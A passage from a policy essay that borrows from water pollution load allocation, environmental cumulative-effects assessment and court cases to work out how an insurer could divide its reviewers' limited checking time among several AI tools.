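| Invoices, summaries, drafting | 20 | 0 | 0 |
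| Summaries, drafting, invoices | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Summaries, invoices, drafting | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The shares are equal, even though the summarizer creates the least work, because at this ceiling the overload occurs only when all three tools are in use. With a lower ceiling, the amount of work each tool creates affects its share. At 75 minutes, for example, the drafting tool and the invoice reader would exceed the ceiling by 15 minutes even without the summarizer. The Shapley shares of the 45-minute overload would then be 18.3 minutes for the drafting tool, 15.8 for the invoice reader and 10.8 for the summarizer.

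For the original ceiling of 100, the four rules give these results if the summarizer arrived last.

| Rule | Drafting tool (50) | Invoice reader (40) | Summarizer (30) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "But for" | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Last arrival | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Proportional | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20 |

Departments would soon learn to lower their share under each rule. If the branch blames the last arrival, a department gains by registering a tool before it needs one, or by adding new functions to an old registration. A department can escape a yes-or-no version of the "but for" test by splitting its tool. If the drafting tool became five modules of 10 minutes each, removing any one would leave a load of 110, so its owner could truthfully say that no single module made the difference.

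The Shapley value has the opposite weakness. If one department owns both the invoice reader and the summarizer and registers them as a single tool, their combined share falls from 13.3 minutes to 10, because the branch now has two tools and each comes last in half of the possible orders. Proportional shares don't change when owners split or merge tools, but they depend on honest estimates. An owner who reports 40 minutes for the drafting tool instead of 50 would lower the tool's share of the 20 minutes from 8.3 to 7.3. The insurer can correct this with time stamps and timed tests, so proportional shares are probably the most practical way to divide minutes.

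Missed errors are much harder to attribute. The Shapley value would require the catch rate for every combination of tools, and ten tools have 1,024 combinations. At 400 planted errors per combination, the claims office would have to plant 409,600 errors, which would take more than 300 years at five a day. It could estimate most combinations with a model, but the shares would depend on the model's assumptions about how the tools interact.

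### Why water law limits each source in advance

Before 1972, federal officials enforcing American water law had to start with a polluted body of water and work backward to prove that a particular discharger was responsible, according to the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). The dissent cites a Senate report that found only one federal enforcement action before 1970. The Clean Water Act replaced this system with permits that set in advance what each discharger may release.

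The 2025 case concerned a permit that partly returned to the old approach. San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats sewage and stormwater for about 250,000 residents, and heavy rain can send untreated sewage into the Pacific. When regulators renewed the permit in 2019, they added bans on any discharge that contributed to a violation of water quality standards or created pollution or a nuisance. The city could follow every specific instruction in its permit and still face penalties if the ocean water fell below the standards.

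On March 4, 2025, the Court ruled 5–4 that the EPA has no authority to impose such "end-result" requirements and that the agency must itself determine what a discharger has to do. The majority relied on the act's wording and history and on its "permit shield", which protects a discharger that complies with its permit. The majority noted that the penalties sought in a separate suit over the city's other plant came to $10 billion.

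The majority also worried about water bodies with several dischargers. A mining association had told the Court that dozens or even hundreds of sources may release pollutants into the same water. If the water fails its standard, the act has no method for dividing responsibility among them. The majority doubted that Congress would have omitted one if it had meant to allow end-result requirements. It added that a single discharger may be unable to correct the problem promptly on its own.

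A similar problem would arise if the insurer's small branch told each tool's owner not to contribute to a catch rate below 80%. Suppose the drafting tool starts producing twice as many letters and the reviewers miss more errors. The summarizer's owner has changed nothing but is now in breach, and may learn of it only months later, when the next seeded-error test is complete. If the summarizer had its own limit of 25 minutes a day, the owner would know in advance what to do and could check compliance every evening.

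Justice Amy Coney Barrett's dissent argued that a limit can state a result and leave the method open. One of her examples was a company that gives each branch a budget and lets its manager decide how to spend it. An individual limit on reviewer-minutes works the same way, since the owner can send out fewer outputs or make each one easier to check. But unlike San Francisco, which was responsible for the condition of the ocean, the branch manager is responsible only for that branch's spending.

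Barrett's other arguments suggest exceptions. San Francisco was the only significant discharger at its ocean outfall, so dividing responsibility was not a problem there. The insurer could similarly set a minimum catch rate for a tool with its own reviewers, although the tool's owner may not control their training or hours. Barrett also defended end-result requirements when the EPA lacks the information to write more specific ones. San Francisco, for example, had not updated its plan for sewage overflows since 1991. When a pilot's review load is not yet known, the insurer could require the owner to stop the pilot if the catch rate drops, and set a limit in minutes once it has measurements.

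Specific limits also take work to write. The law firm Jones Day warned in its summary of the ruling, *U.S. Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority*, that permits might take longer, at a time when about a third of renewals were already backlogged. The insurer has ten tools to consider rather than thousands of pipes, so writing its limits should take little work.

The case therefore supports giving each deployment its own limit in advance, at least where several share the same reviewers. These limits protect owners from blame for other people's tools, but they don't guarantee good checking. Even if all ten of the claims office's tools stayed within their limits, reviewers could miss too many errors because the ceiling was too high or the outputs became harder to check. The risk committee would be responsible for that failure and would have to revise the limits. Similarly,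 the federal policy on sewer overflows requires some permits to include a provision that lets the authority reopen them if the controls fail to meet water quality standards.

### Ways to divide a ceiling

According to the EPA's *Allocations*, a guide to dividing pollutant loads, the agency's 1991 technical support document lists 19 schemes for dividing a load among point sources and allows any other reasonable scheme that meets state requirements. The listed schemes include equal percentage cuts, equal loads, equal cost per pound of pollutant removed, the lowest total cost, and charges for each pound released. Another links the required treatment to the income of the community that pays for it.

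The small branch, which has to cut 20 minutes, can illustrate three of these. Suppose each minute cut from the drafting tool costs the insurer €4, each minute from the invoice reader €1 and each minute from the summarizer €6, because staff lose some of the tools' benefit.

| Scheme | Drafting tool | Invoice reader | Summarizer | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, over the ceiling | 50 | 40 | 30 | |
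| Equal percentage cuts | 41.7 | 33.3 | 25 | €70 |
| Equal loads | 35 | 35 | 30 | €65 |
| Lowest total cost | 50 | 20 | 30 | €20 |

Under equal loads, the summarizer keeps its 30 minutes because it needs less than a third of the ceiling, and the other two tools divide the remaining 70. An owner could exploit this scheme by splitting one tool into two and claiming an equal load for each. The lowest-cost scheme saves €50 a day compared with equal percentages, but it halves the invoice reader's minutes while the other tools keep all of theirs. The invoice reader's owner may fairly object that the tool didn't cause the whole overload.

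The effect of equal percentage cuts depends on which load they are measured from. In water regulation, the percentage is often the share of its raw waste that a plant removes, so earlier reductions count. Suppose one of the claims office's tools would create 400 minutes of checking, but its owner has already reduced this to 240 by fixing common mistakes. Another tool has always needed 240. If their combined load must fall by 7.5%, from 480 minutes to 444, equal percentage cuts from today's loads would leave each tool with 222. Equal percentage cuts from the original loads would leave the improved tool with 277.5 and the other with 166.5. Using today's load discourages owners from improving a tool before the committee sets limits, but the original load has to be estimated, and the owner could inflate the estimate.

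The measurements don't determine which scheme is right. *Approaches to the Allocation of Loads in TMDLs* (Boese, 2002) quotes the National Academies' 2001 judgment that allocation is "first and foremost a policy decision on how to distribute costs". Boese reviewed 176 approved TMDLs and found that a large majority gave only the resulting allocation, with no method or criteria. Many of the decisions came from trial-and-error runs of a computer model, with no record of the policy reasons. An insurer could repeat this mistake by adjusting a spreadsheet until the total falls to 2,700. The committee should record why it chose its scheme, so that a department that loses minutes can challenge the reason.

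Trading lets owners move toward the lowest cost after the committee has set the limits. Suppose the small branch starts with equal percentage cuts. The invoice reader's owner can save another 13.3 minutes at €1 each and sell them for €3 each, 8.3 to the drafting tool's owner and 5 to the summarizer's. All three owners gain, and the loads end up at 50, 20 and 30, as under the lowest-cost scheme, except that the buyers now compensate the owner who makes the cuts.

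*The Economics of Total Maximum Daily Loads* also suggests that trading may achieve water quality goals at lower cost. Boese found that states had considered trading only sporadically by 2002 and had a very limited record of using it with TMDLs.

Trades also require that a minute from one tool can replace a minute from another. The EPA makes a similar point about rivers, where a kilogram of pollution may do more damage at one place or season than at another. If only two reviewers can check translations, an hour saved on invoices doesn't give them an extra hour, so the insurer would have to allow translation minutes to be traded only for other translation minutes. If one manager is in charge of all ten tools, negotiation would probably work as well as a market.

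### Dividing the claims office's 180 excess minutes

A 6.25% cut to each of the ten registered deployments, at 240 minutes each, and to everyday staff use, at 480 minutes, would remove the 180-minute excess. But the insurer may be unable to limit unregistered use, in which case the ten deployments must absorb the whole cut. If staff use also grows by half, to 720 minutes, the excess rises to 420 minutes.

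| Assumption about staff use | Staff use | Limit for each deployment | Cut for each deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes an equal share of the cut | 450 | 225 | 6.25% |
| Stays at its present level | 480 | 222 | 7.5% |
| Grows by half | 720 | 198 | 17.5% |

In each case the total is 2,700. Growth in unregistered use can therefore force larger cuts on the registered tools than the original overload did. Permitted dischargers face the same risk in watersheds where nobody controls the runoff.

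Strict limits may even increase staff use of public chatbots, since some adjusters may turn to them if the drafting tool has to produce fewer letters. If 100 of the minutes cut from registered tools return in this way, the office is again 100 minutes over its allocation, and the new work is harder to see. The insurer should repeat the staff diaries soon after it imposes the limits.

The deployments also have to reduce checking time without skipping necessary checks. A tool's checking time could fall from 240 minutes to 222 if it produced 7.5% fewer outputs, or if it showed its evidence beside each answer so that a careful check took less time.

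The office may also want a reserve for an eleventh tool, which would raise the required cut to 420 minutes. If staff use stayed at its present level, each deployment would lose 17.5%, the same cut that a 50% rise in staff use would require without the reserve. Providing for both the new tool and the rise in staff use would take 27.5%. A reserve would take minutes from existing users every day for a tool that might never arrive. Without one, the next tool would have to wait until a place became free.

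The 300-minute margin of safety covers uncertainty in the estimate of the claims office's ceiling. An eleventh tool wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, so the margin isn't available for it. Werbach (2010), in *Third Party TMDLs*, a presentation on what the EPA approves, likewise rules out using a river's margin of safety for growth.

Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental agency, rations unused capacity among newcomers. In its procedure for suspended solids, a new or increased discharge counts as minor if it lowers the water's capacity to absorb solids by no more than 2.5%. Between 2.5% and 10%, the permit writer should assess the cumulative effects on the same stretch of water. The agency also keeps a running tally of the increases it has allowed and the capacity they have used. An office with 400 spare minutes could similarly let through tools that take up to 10 minutes each on a short entry,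 but only until newcomers had together used 40 minutes, so that eleven small tools could not pass unnoticed.

### Weighing load against benefit and harm

Equal cuts treat a tool that prevents serious suffering the same as one that tidies file names. Vermont's rules for dividing a river's capacity have a broader set of guiding priorities, beginning with maximum protection of the water, followed by equity among existing dischargers, comparable capacity for future growth, and the best ratio of benefit to cost.

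An organization could adapt this in two steps. It would first fix how much checking each kind of harm requires, so that no tool could buy its way out of checks by being profitable. It would then take minutes from the deployments with the lowest

priority = (daily benefit − expected daily harm) / reviewer-minutes per day.

Benefit is the gain over doing the work without the tool. Expected harm is the number of faulty outputs times the share that reviewers miss times the damage from each missed error. Nobody has tested this proposed rule in an office, but an example with invented figures can show where it might fail.

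Suppose the office's reviewers catch 80% of errors, and these three tools have the lowest priorities of the ten. Each needs 240 minutes.

| Tool | Daily benefit | Missed errors per day | Harm per missed error | Expected daily harm | Priority (per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies | €1,200 | 2 | €50 | €100 | €4.58 |
| Reads invoices | €600 | 1.2 | €100 | €120 | €2.00 |
| Recommends refusals | €900 | 0.4 | €2,000 | €800 | €0.42 |

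Under the rule, the office would cut all 180 minutes from the tool that recommends refusals, at a net loss of €75 a day. Cutting 60 minutes from each of the three tools would lose €420. If the office ranked the tools by benefit alone, the invoice reader would come last, and cutting its use by 180 minutes would lose €360. In this example, the severity of harm changes which tool the office should cut.

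But the result depends on the estimate of €2,000 of harm per wrongful refusal, which is hard to establish. If the harm were less than €1,050, the invoice reader would have the lowest priority instead. The owner of the refusal tool could also avoid the cut by claiming a daily benefit of €1,350 instead of €900. The committee should therefore ask someone other than the owner to estimate the benefit, and check whether the ranking stays the same with other plausible figures. If it doesn't, equal percentage cuts are easier to defend.

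The formula also treats every minute spent on a tool as equally valuable. In practice, an owner would give up the least useful outputs first, so taking 20 minutes from each of nine tools may do less damage than taking 180 from one. The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The insurer gets most of the benefit from faster refusals, while claimants bear the harm from wrong ones. Minimum catch rates for each kind of harm partly protect claimants, but the committee still has to decide whether a euro saved by the insurer can offset a euro lost by a claimant.

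Cutting a tool's output can also send work back to the reviewers, whereas a factory that reduces its waste doesn't use up the river in some other way. If the claims office uses the refusal tool for only a quarter of the cases, somebody must decide the rest without it. If this took the ten reviewers 300 minutes a day, they would save 180 minutes of checking but lose 300 minutes of capacity, so the cut would make the overload worse. Before it applies the ranking, the committee has to find out who will do the work the tool no longer does.

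### A limit per source without a ceiling

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals publish them, limits each source but not the total. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. From October 1, 2026, each submitter may send in two papers a month and have no more than three active at a time. Boboris (2026) announced the cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap while arXiv decides how to handle increasingly capable AI tools and improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month's papers had led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

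In October, the first month under the cap, submissions rose 4.4% from September to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen even more without the cap, and one month of data isn't enough to tell whether it works. But the cap doesn't limit total submissions, which can grow with the number of people submitting. It permits 50,000 papers in a month if 25,000 people submit, and 80,000 if 40,000 do.

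Limiting the total was only part of the cap's purpose. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors took up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with low-quality papers (Gault, 2026). Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result. The cap might divide moderators' time more fairly even while the total grows. To find out, arXiv would need to compare waiting times and the moderator time spent on the heaviest submitters before and after October.

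Submitters can also get around the cap. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. An office department could do the same by registering one tool under two names. A limit for the whole department would prevent this if the committee can tell which department each tool serves.

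Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap on other grounds, arguing that it uses policy to restore the slower pace of research before AI, limits the flow of science to what volunteers have time for, and counts even rejected papers toward a submitter's limit of two. The complaint is fair about any limit that treats good and bad work alike, and it gives an insurer reason to spend more of its reviewers' minutes on a tool with a better record. But the reviewers' time is still limited, and unchecked insurance claims can do more immediate damage than an unscreened paper.

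Individual limits protect the claims office's ceiling only if their sum, plus staff use and the margin of safety, stays within it. With ten limits of 222 minutes, staff use of 480 and a margin of 300, the total is exactly 3,000. An eleventh tool with the same limit would use up most of the margin, and a twelfth would push the actual load to 3,144, even if every owner complied. The committee must therefore lower the existing limits or use a reserve before it admits another tool.

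### Authority inside an organization

Several bodies share authority over water pollution. Werbach explains that the EPA approves the loads in a TMDL but not the permit limits, the timetable or the method of implementation. A separate permit process turns each point source's allocation into a limit. The insurer's management, by contrast, can itself set the ceiling, divide it, rewrite a tool's instructions and switch the tool off the same day. It has authority over nearly all its sources, except for AI-written material from outside and whatever staff use without telling anyone.

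Internal politics can weaken that authority. A sales director whose tool brings in revenue may persuade the committee to exempt it, or a chief executive may have promised the board that a particular tool will succeed. If the claims office exempts one of its ten tools from the cut of 180 minutes, the other nine must give up 8.3% instead of 7.5%. If it exempts three, the other seven must give up 10.7%, and their owners have more reason to ask for exemptions too. Vendor contracts can have a similar effect, since a department that has paid for a year of unlimited use will not want to use less.

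The people who would benefit from a strict limit usually have less influence. Reviewers may report to the manager whose tools they check, and claimants have no seat on the committee. If the committee is made up of the heads of departments that own tools, they can all avoid a cut by raising the ceiling from 3,000 minutes to 3,200, or by calling the margin of safety unnecessary. A state that loosened a river's pollution limit this way would need the EPA's approval and might face a lawsuit, like the one Friends of the Earth brought over the Anacostia. Outsiders don't usually review or challenge an insurer's internal budget.

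The organization can separate the people who want reviewers' time from the people who set the limits on it. For example, the head of internal audit could have to approve any increase in the ceiling, and only after a new seeded-error test at the higher load. Exemptions could expire after three months and include a list of the tools that will get fewer review minutes in the meantime. Neither rule would stop a determined chief executive from overloading the reviewers, but both would leave a record of who decided to do it.

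## How cumulative effects assessment has worked in practice

Organizations do not yet have a track record of assessing the combined load on their reviewers, but governments have assessed cumulative effects on the environment for decades. At least 180 countries require some form of environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's effects done before a government approves it. Nelson and Shirley searched the laws of 195 countries and found provisions on cumulative effects in 113 national laws and in ten international environmental agreements. According to Blakley and Russell's *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (2019), Brazil has required cumulative effects assessments since 1986, Mexico since 1988 and New Zealand since 1991.

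The count of 113 includes laws that only mention cumulative effects at some stage of the process. It leaves out provincial laws, laws for single industries and laws that aren't online. It also covers only what legislatures have enacted, so it doesn't measure what assessors do. Nelson and Shirley expect these laws not to reach their potential unless governments implement them better.

Listing every contributor may help assessors discover harmful activities that nobody regulates. Nelson and Shirley give an Australian example, although it comes from an ordinary impact assessment. The assessment of a coal mine planned in the habitat of an endangered finch drew attention to how other laws had failed to stop the land clearing that caused the bird's decline.

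### What evaluations have found

A 2001 evaluation examined 12 Canadian assessments from federal and provincial reviews of several kinds of project. It found that assessors did too little to distinguish the cumulative effects study from the ordinary assessment, set its scope poorly, and did weak analysis and follow-up. The sample is small, but it includes major panel reviews, which one would expect to be done better than routine permit reviews.

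By 2006, Canadian critics were arguing that cumulative effects were being studied as part of the wrong decision, which was whether to approve a single project. A company that wants to open a mine needs a study of that mine, and both the company and the officials concentrate on whether it can go ahead. Nobody in that process is responsible for whether the local caribou survive. Assessors also rarely knew how much disturbance a population could tolerate, so they usually had no limit to compare the total disturbance with. They handled likely future projects badly, and they treated cumulative effects as separate from the project's own effects, even though what a new road does to a caribou herd depends on what earlier roads have done to it.

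The critics wanted governments to study whole regions instead. Blakley and Russell reviewed 171 papers published between 2008 and 2018 and found that researchers were still calling for this. They cite numerous reports that cumulative effects assessment had been rather ineffective, and they describe it as often just one more hurdle to approval. They see more innovation in regional studies, perhaps because the people who do them usually work outside the approval process. Their picture may be too gloomy, since they covered only English-language journals and acknowledge that much good practical work appears in government and technical reports.

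*Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) examined the US Bureau of Land Management's environmental studies for decisions completed before 2020 in Alaska and Colorado. Staff frequently considered cumulative effects, but in studies of particular sites they rarely gave their methods, sources or the scope of the analysis. The broader studies that these site studies relied on included such details more often. The bureau analyzed air quality in more detail than other resources, possibly because air quality has numerical standards and established models.

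Rutherford and colleagues also examined lawsuits and appeals that ended between 2010 and 2020. The challenges over cumulative effects focused on cases where the bureau had not analyzed them at all. An agency may therefore have more reason to include a paragraph on cumulative effects than to make that paragraph useful.

An office could easily do the same by writing "We considered the effect on reviewers and expect it to be minor," which would count as consideration. A reader can check that claim only if the entry also gives the figures and their source, for example that six reviewers have 360 minutes a day, that the tools need 420, and that both figures come from time stamps collected in May.

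These evaluations were mostly of documents and procedures. They did not compare the condition of rivers or herds after good and bad assessments, so they are better evidence that the practice is weak than of how much damage this has caused.

### The end of the federal requirement in the United States

The United States, where cumulative effects assessment began, has largely dropped the requirement at the federal level. The Council on Environmental Quality's rules had required agencies to consider cumulative impacts since 1978. The Council issued an interim rule in February 2025 removing all versions of these rules, and made the removal final on January 8, 2026.

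In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Council on Environmental Quality explains that the National Environmental Policy Act gives it only an advisory role. Its power to bind other agencies had come from an order that President Carter issued in 1977, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Council concluded that this left it no choice but to withdraw the rules, so it did not need to consider whether they had worked.

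The public submitted about 108,000 comments, about 90,000 of them form letters. Critics predicted confusion and more lawsuits, and pointed out that states had built their own procedures around the federal rules. The Council replied that the predicted lawsuits were speculative, that each agency still had its own procedures, and that these objections could not give it authority it lacked.

This legal weakness was known by 1989, when the Council's chairman asked Congress for clear statutory authority because rules based on a presidential order were always open to challenge. Congress never granted it. An insurer's assessment rule would be similarly fragile if it rested only on one chief risk officer's request. A successor would find it harder to cancel the rule if the board had adopted it as policy.

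The Department of the Interior, which includes the Bureau of Land Management, issued its own final rule on February 24, 2026. The preamble to its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) describes "cumulative" effects as an artificial category that does not appear in the statute. Under the new procedures, the department's bureaus may analyze the effects of separate projects but don't have to, which follows the Supreme Court's wording in *Seven County*. If a bureau does analyze them, it must explain where it set the limits of its analysis.

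The Department of the Interior maintains that the statute requires bureaus to consider the same effects as before, but the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* describes the change as removing the requirement for cumulative analysis. The second description is more useful for understanding what a bureau has to do, because cumulative analysis is now optional.

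The Department of the Interior moved most of its old provisions to a handbook, which it can change more quickly. Critics objected that a handbook is harder to enforce. The department's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) lists provisions that the department dropped without replacement, including one on past actions in cumulative effects analysis and one on adaptive management, which means adjusting a project as its results come in.

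The government's other reasons were delay and cost. In 2023, Congress had set a two-year deadline for a full environmental impact statement. The table shows the median time agencies took from announcing a statement to publishing the final version.

| Period | Interior Department (years) | All federal agencies (years) | Statements by all agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 621 |
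| 2017–2020 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 436 |
| 2021–2024 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 232 |

Critics argued that agencies were already getting faster under the old rules. The department answered that the agencies may have been faster only because they had fewer statements to write, and that Congress had also provided extra money for reviews. Both explanations are plausible, and the median times were still above two years.

The evidence on cost is thinner. The department assumed that finishing a statement within two years would cut its cost by 40%, or about $787,000. It applied this figure to the 413 Interior statements that had taken longer than two years between 2010 and 2024, and estimated a saving of about $21.7 million a year. But it acknowledges that it doesn't normally track these costs and that a slower statement doesn't necessarily cost more. The larger economic argument is that delay holds up useful projects.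 The department cites an estimate that a six-year delay in starting public projects costs the country more than $3.7 trillion.

All these figures are for entire reviews. They don't show how much time or money agencies spent on cumulative effects, so they can't show how much the country saves by making that part optional.

*Interior claws back NEPA regs* (Northey and Streater, 2026) reports that critics also called the rule illegal, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum defended it by arguing that the act had become a weapon. Earthjustice told the department that its process for revising the rules was unlawful and inadequate.

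Other commenters worried about bias, because companies applying for permits may now write their own impact statements, whereas before they could write only the shorter assessments. The department replied that Congress settled this question in 2023 when it told agencies to allow the practice. The department requires applicants to sign a statement of professional integrity and hand over their supporting studies, and its own officials must evaluate the work independently. These safeguards may catch false statements, but they are less likely to reveal a neighboring project that the applicant never looked for, particularly now that no one is required to look for such projects.

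Follow-up has also weakened. Agencies can exempt whole categories of action that normally have no significant effect, and can cite earlier environmental studies as evidence for a new exemption. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that previous guidance required agencies to check the predictions in those studies by monitoring what happened afterward. The Council's April 2026 guidance lets agencies rely on the studies without that check.

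### Many permits and one treaty

A Canadian court case shows what can happen when a government approves projects for decades without an effective limit on the total. The Blueberry River First Nations live in northeastern British Columbia, and their ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protects their rights to hunt, trap and fish, but lets the government "take up" land for purposes such as settlement, mining and logging. The province later authorized oil and gas wells, logging, mines, hydroelectric works and farmland across the territory.

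Earlier treaty cases had focused on a single permit or regulation. In *Yahey v. British Columbia*, decided by the Supreme Court of British Columbia in 2021, the Blueberry River First Nations argued instead that the combined effect of many projects had violated their rights, even though no single project had. The province pointed to its separate systems for managing forestry, wildlife, and oil and gas, its policies on cumulative effects, and its consultations with the community. It also argued that the legal test was whether it had taken up so much land that no meaningful rights remained.

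Justice Burke ruled for the First Nations on June 29, 2021, after a trial that ran from 2019 to late 2020. According to the evidence, about 85% of the area they claimed was within 250 meters of an industrial disturbance. Burke found that they no longer had enough suitable land to exercise their rights meaningfully, and that the province had significantly diminished those rights without justification. The province had known of their concerns for at least a decade but had no appropriate and enforceable way to assess the combined effects or to protect the treaty rights from them. *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021) describes this as the first time a court had held that the cumulative effects of multiple projects could infringe a treaty.

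Policies on cumulative effects had therefore not been enough. Officials could decide how much weight to give the total effect, and no rule set the point at which they had to stop issuing permits. West Coast Environmental Law (2021), an advocacy group, summarized the failings as fragmentation, lack of accountability, unenforceability and delay.

Burke declared that the province could no longer authorize activities that unjustifiably infringed the treaty rights. She suspended this declaration for six months and left existing approvals in place, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights*. She also ordered the province to negotiate with the First Nations over how to manage the combined effects, as Hamilton and Ettinger's *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* (2021) explains.

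The province did not appeal. In January 2023, the two sides signed an agreement that limits new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year, which gave officials in the area their first number to compare total disturbance with. The agreement also reduces logging and pays for restoration.

The limit slows the growth of the damage but doesn't reverse it. At 750 hectares a year, companies could disturb another 7,500 hectares in a decade, so the condition of the land also depends on how much of it people restore. Area is also only a rough measure of harm to the hunting, trapping and fishing that the treaty protects, because a small clearing in the wrong place may do more harm than a large one elsewhere. The agreement will have succeeded only if people can again live from the land as the treaty promised, which will take much longer to establish than whether companies stayed within the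 limit.

### Credit for reductions that had not happened

The Netherlands did have numbers, but its program failed for a different reason. Livestock manure, traffic and industry release nitrogen compounds that settle on heaths, bogs and dunes. Above a critical level, grasses and other fast-growing plants crowd out the species that depend on poor soil. Deposition at many protected sites was already above this level, so almost any new farm or road added to the excess. Under the European Union's Habitats Directive, an authority may approve a project only if it is certain that the project won't harm the integrity of a protected site.

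In July 2015, the Dutch government introduced a national program to get around this obstacle. It assessed the whole program once instead of assessing each farm separately. It forecast how far deposition would fall from cleaner barns and other measures, added the expected benefit of restoring damaged habitats, and let new projects use up part of the predicted improvement. Projects with small effects only had to notify the authorities or were exempt.

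This was close to what critics of project-by-project assessment had asked for, with one calculation for all sources and a shared budget. But the permits took effect immediately, while the reductions were still forecasts. If the reductions came late or were smaller than expected, the protected sites would receive the extra nitrogen anyway.

Environmental groups challenged the permits. In November 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a country could assess many projects through one program, but held that the assessment could count a measure's benefit only if that benefit was certain when the assessment was made. On May 29, 2019, the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, ruled that the program did not meet this standard and could not support new permits. By a widely reported estimate, about 18,000 construction projects stalled. Thousands of farmers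 and other businesses that had relied on a notification had no valid permission for what they were already doing.

The Dutch government later exempted the building phase of projects from nitrogen permits, partly on the basis of planned reductions, but the Council of State struck down the exemption in November 2022. In December 2024, the same court limited how far companies could offset new emissions against those their existing permits allowed. In January 2025, a court in The Hague ordered the state to bring nitrogen below the critical level on half of the area of nitrogen-sensitive nature by the end of 2030, a target that was already in law. The state appealed.

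A claims office could easily make the Dutch mistake. Suppose ten reviewers have reached their limit of 2,700 minutes a day, and a vendor promises an update next spring that will save 300 of them. The risk committee approves an eleventh tool now, adding 222 minutes a day. Until spring the load is 2,922 minutes, which uses most of the safety margin. If the update then saves only 100 minutes, the load is still 2,822, and by then a department depends on the new tool. Under the European court's test, the committee would have to wait until the saving was certain, which in an office would usually mean until somebody had measured it.

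The delay could mean going without a useful eleventh tool all winter. But early approval can also harm the people who receive it. In the Dutch case, they invested based on someone else's calculation and lost their legal security when it failed.

### A mine that Canada refused

Assessments sometimes change decisions. The Harvard program notes that federal reviews in the United States have often improved projects by producing information about their design and alternatives. This is a benefit of environmental review in general, and it is harder to find cases where the analysis of cumulative effects changed the outcome.

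The Prosperity project, a proposed gold and copper mine in British Columbia, is a partial example. The province approved it in January 2010. A federal review panel then found that the mine would have significant adverse effects on fish and on First Nations' use of the land. It also found that the mine, together with past, present and likely future projects, would have a significant cumulative effect on grizzly bears in the South Chilcotin region. The federal government rejected the mine that November and a redesigned version in 2014.

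The cumulative finding probably didn't decide the case alone. The original plan would have drained a lake that was important to the Tsilhqot'in people, which might have been enough to stop the mine. But unlike in many Canadian assessments, the panel that judged significance was independent of the company, and the government that received its report was able and willing to reject the mine.

### Which causes of failure an organization would share

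**The proponent does the study.** The same would happen by default in most organizations, since the department that wants a tool fills in the tool's ledger entry. Independent review of the finished entry only partly solves this, because it covers only what the entry contains. Somebody outside the department should also ask the team what it is already responsible for checking.

An insurer whose committee only "takes account of" reviewers' workload would, like British Columbia, have no binding threshold. A limit such as the claims office's 2,700 minutes helps only if the committee decides in advance what happens when the load exceeds it.

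**No follow-up.** If nobody compares predictions with results, assessors can repeat the same mistake for years. Using time stamps to correct the ledger each quarter would prevent this, and it is much easier than follow-up in a forest, where a caribou population may take decades to respond to a road.

Organizations are particularly prone to counting future reductions before they happen, because software vendors constantly promise improvements and managers have often already announced the savings.

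British Columbia managed forestry, wildlife, and oil and gas through separate systems. An insurer's departments may likewise approve AI tools separately, which is the reason to keep one ledger for each group of reviewers.

Other causes matter less inside an organization. Environmental assessors often can't find out what competing companies plan to build, but an insurer can ask its own departments about their plans. Assessors also rarely know how much disturbance an ecosystem can tolerate and can't safely experiment to find out, whereas an insurer can safely test its own limits with seeded errors at different workloads. An insurer can also switch off a harmful tool, while a government can't quickly restore an old forest. The American dispute over whether a statute lets an agency issue binding rules has no real equivalent in a company, because its board can adopt its own policy.

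Officials in British Columbia and the Netherlands kept issuing permits until courts stopped them, and the people who sued had rights or laws they could rely on. An insurer's reviewers and claimants rarely have such rights, so the insurer depends more on an internal check, such as the head of internal audit's power to refuse a higher ceiling.

The advice to assess whole regions is also easier for an insurer to follow than for most governments. Once a year, before anyone proposes another tool, it could assess everything that one group of reviewers has to check. No department would be waiting for approval, so nobody would have an immediate reason to want a low total.

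## How watershed load allocation has worked in practice

A yearly assessment can show that an insurer's reviewers have too much to check, but it doesn't make any department send them less. A pollution budget is meant to limit what each source discharges by giving it a share of the allowed total. The US Environmental Protection Agency had approved about 50,000 of these budgets, called total maximum daily loads (TMDLs), by 2013, so there is a long record of whether polluters kept to their shares.

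### The national audit of 2013

For *Clean Water Act* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, drew a random sample of 191 from the nearly 35,000 total maximum daily loads (TMDLs) that were more than five years old. It asked the responsible state officials how each had turned out, and they answered for 177. Where they knew the result, 83% of TMDLs had met their targets for point sources such as factories and sewage plants, but only 20% had met their targets for nonpoint sources such as farm runoff. Pollution had fallen in many of the waters, but few fully met their quality standards.

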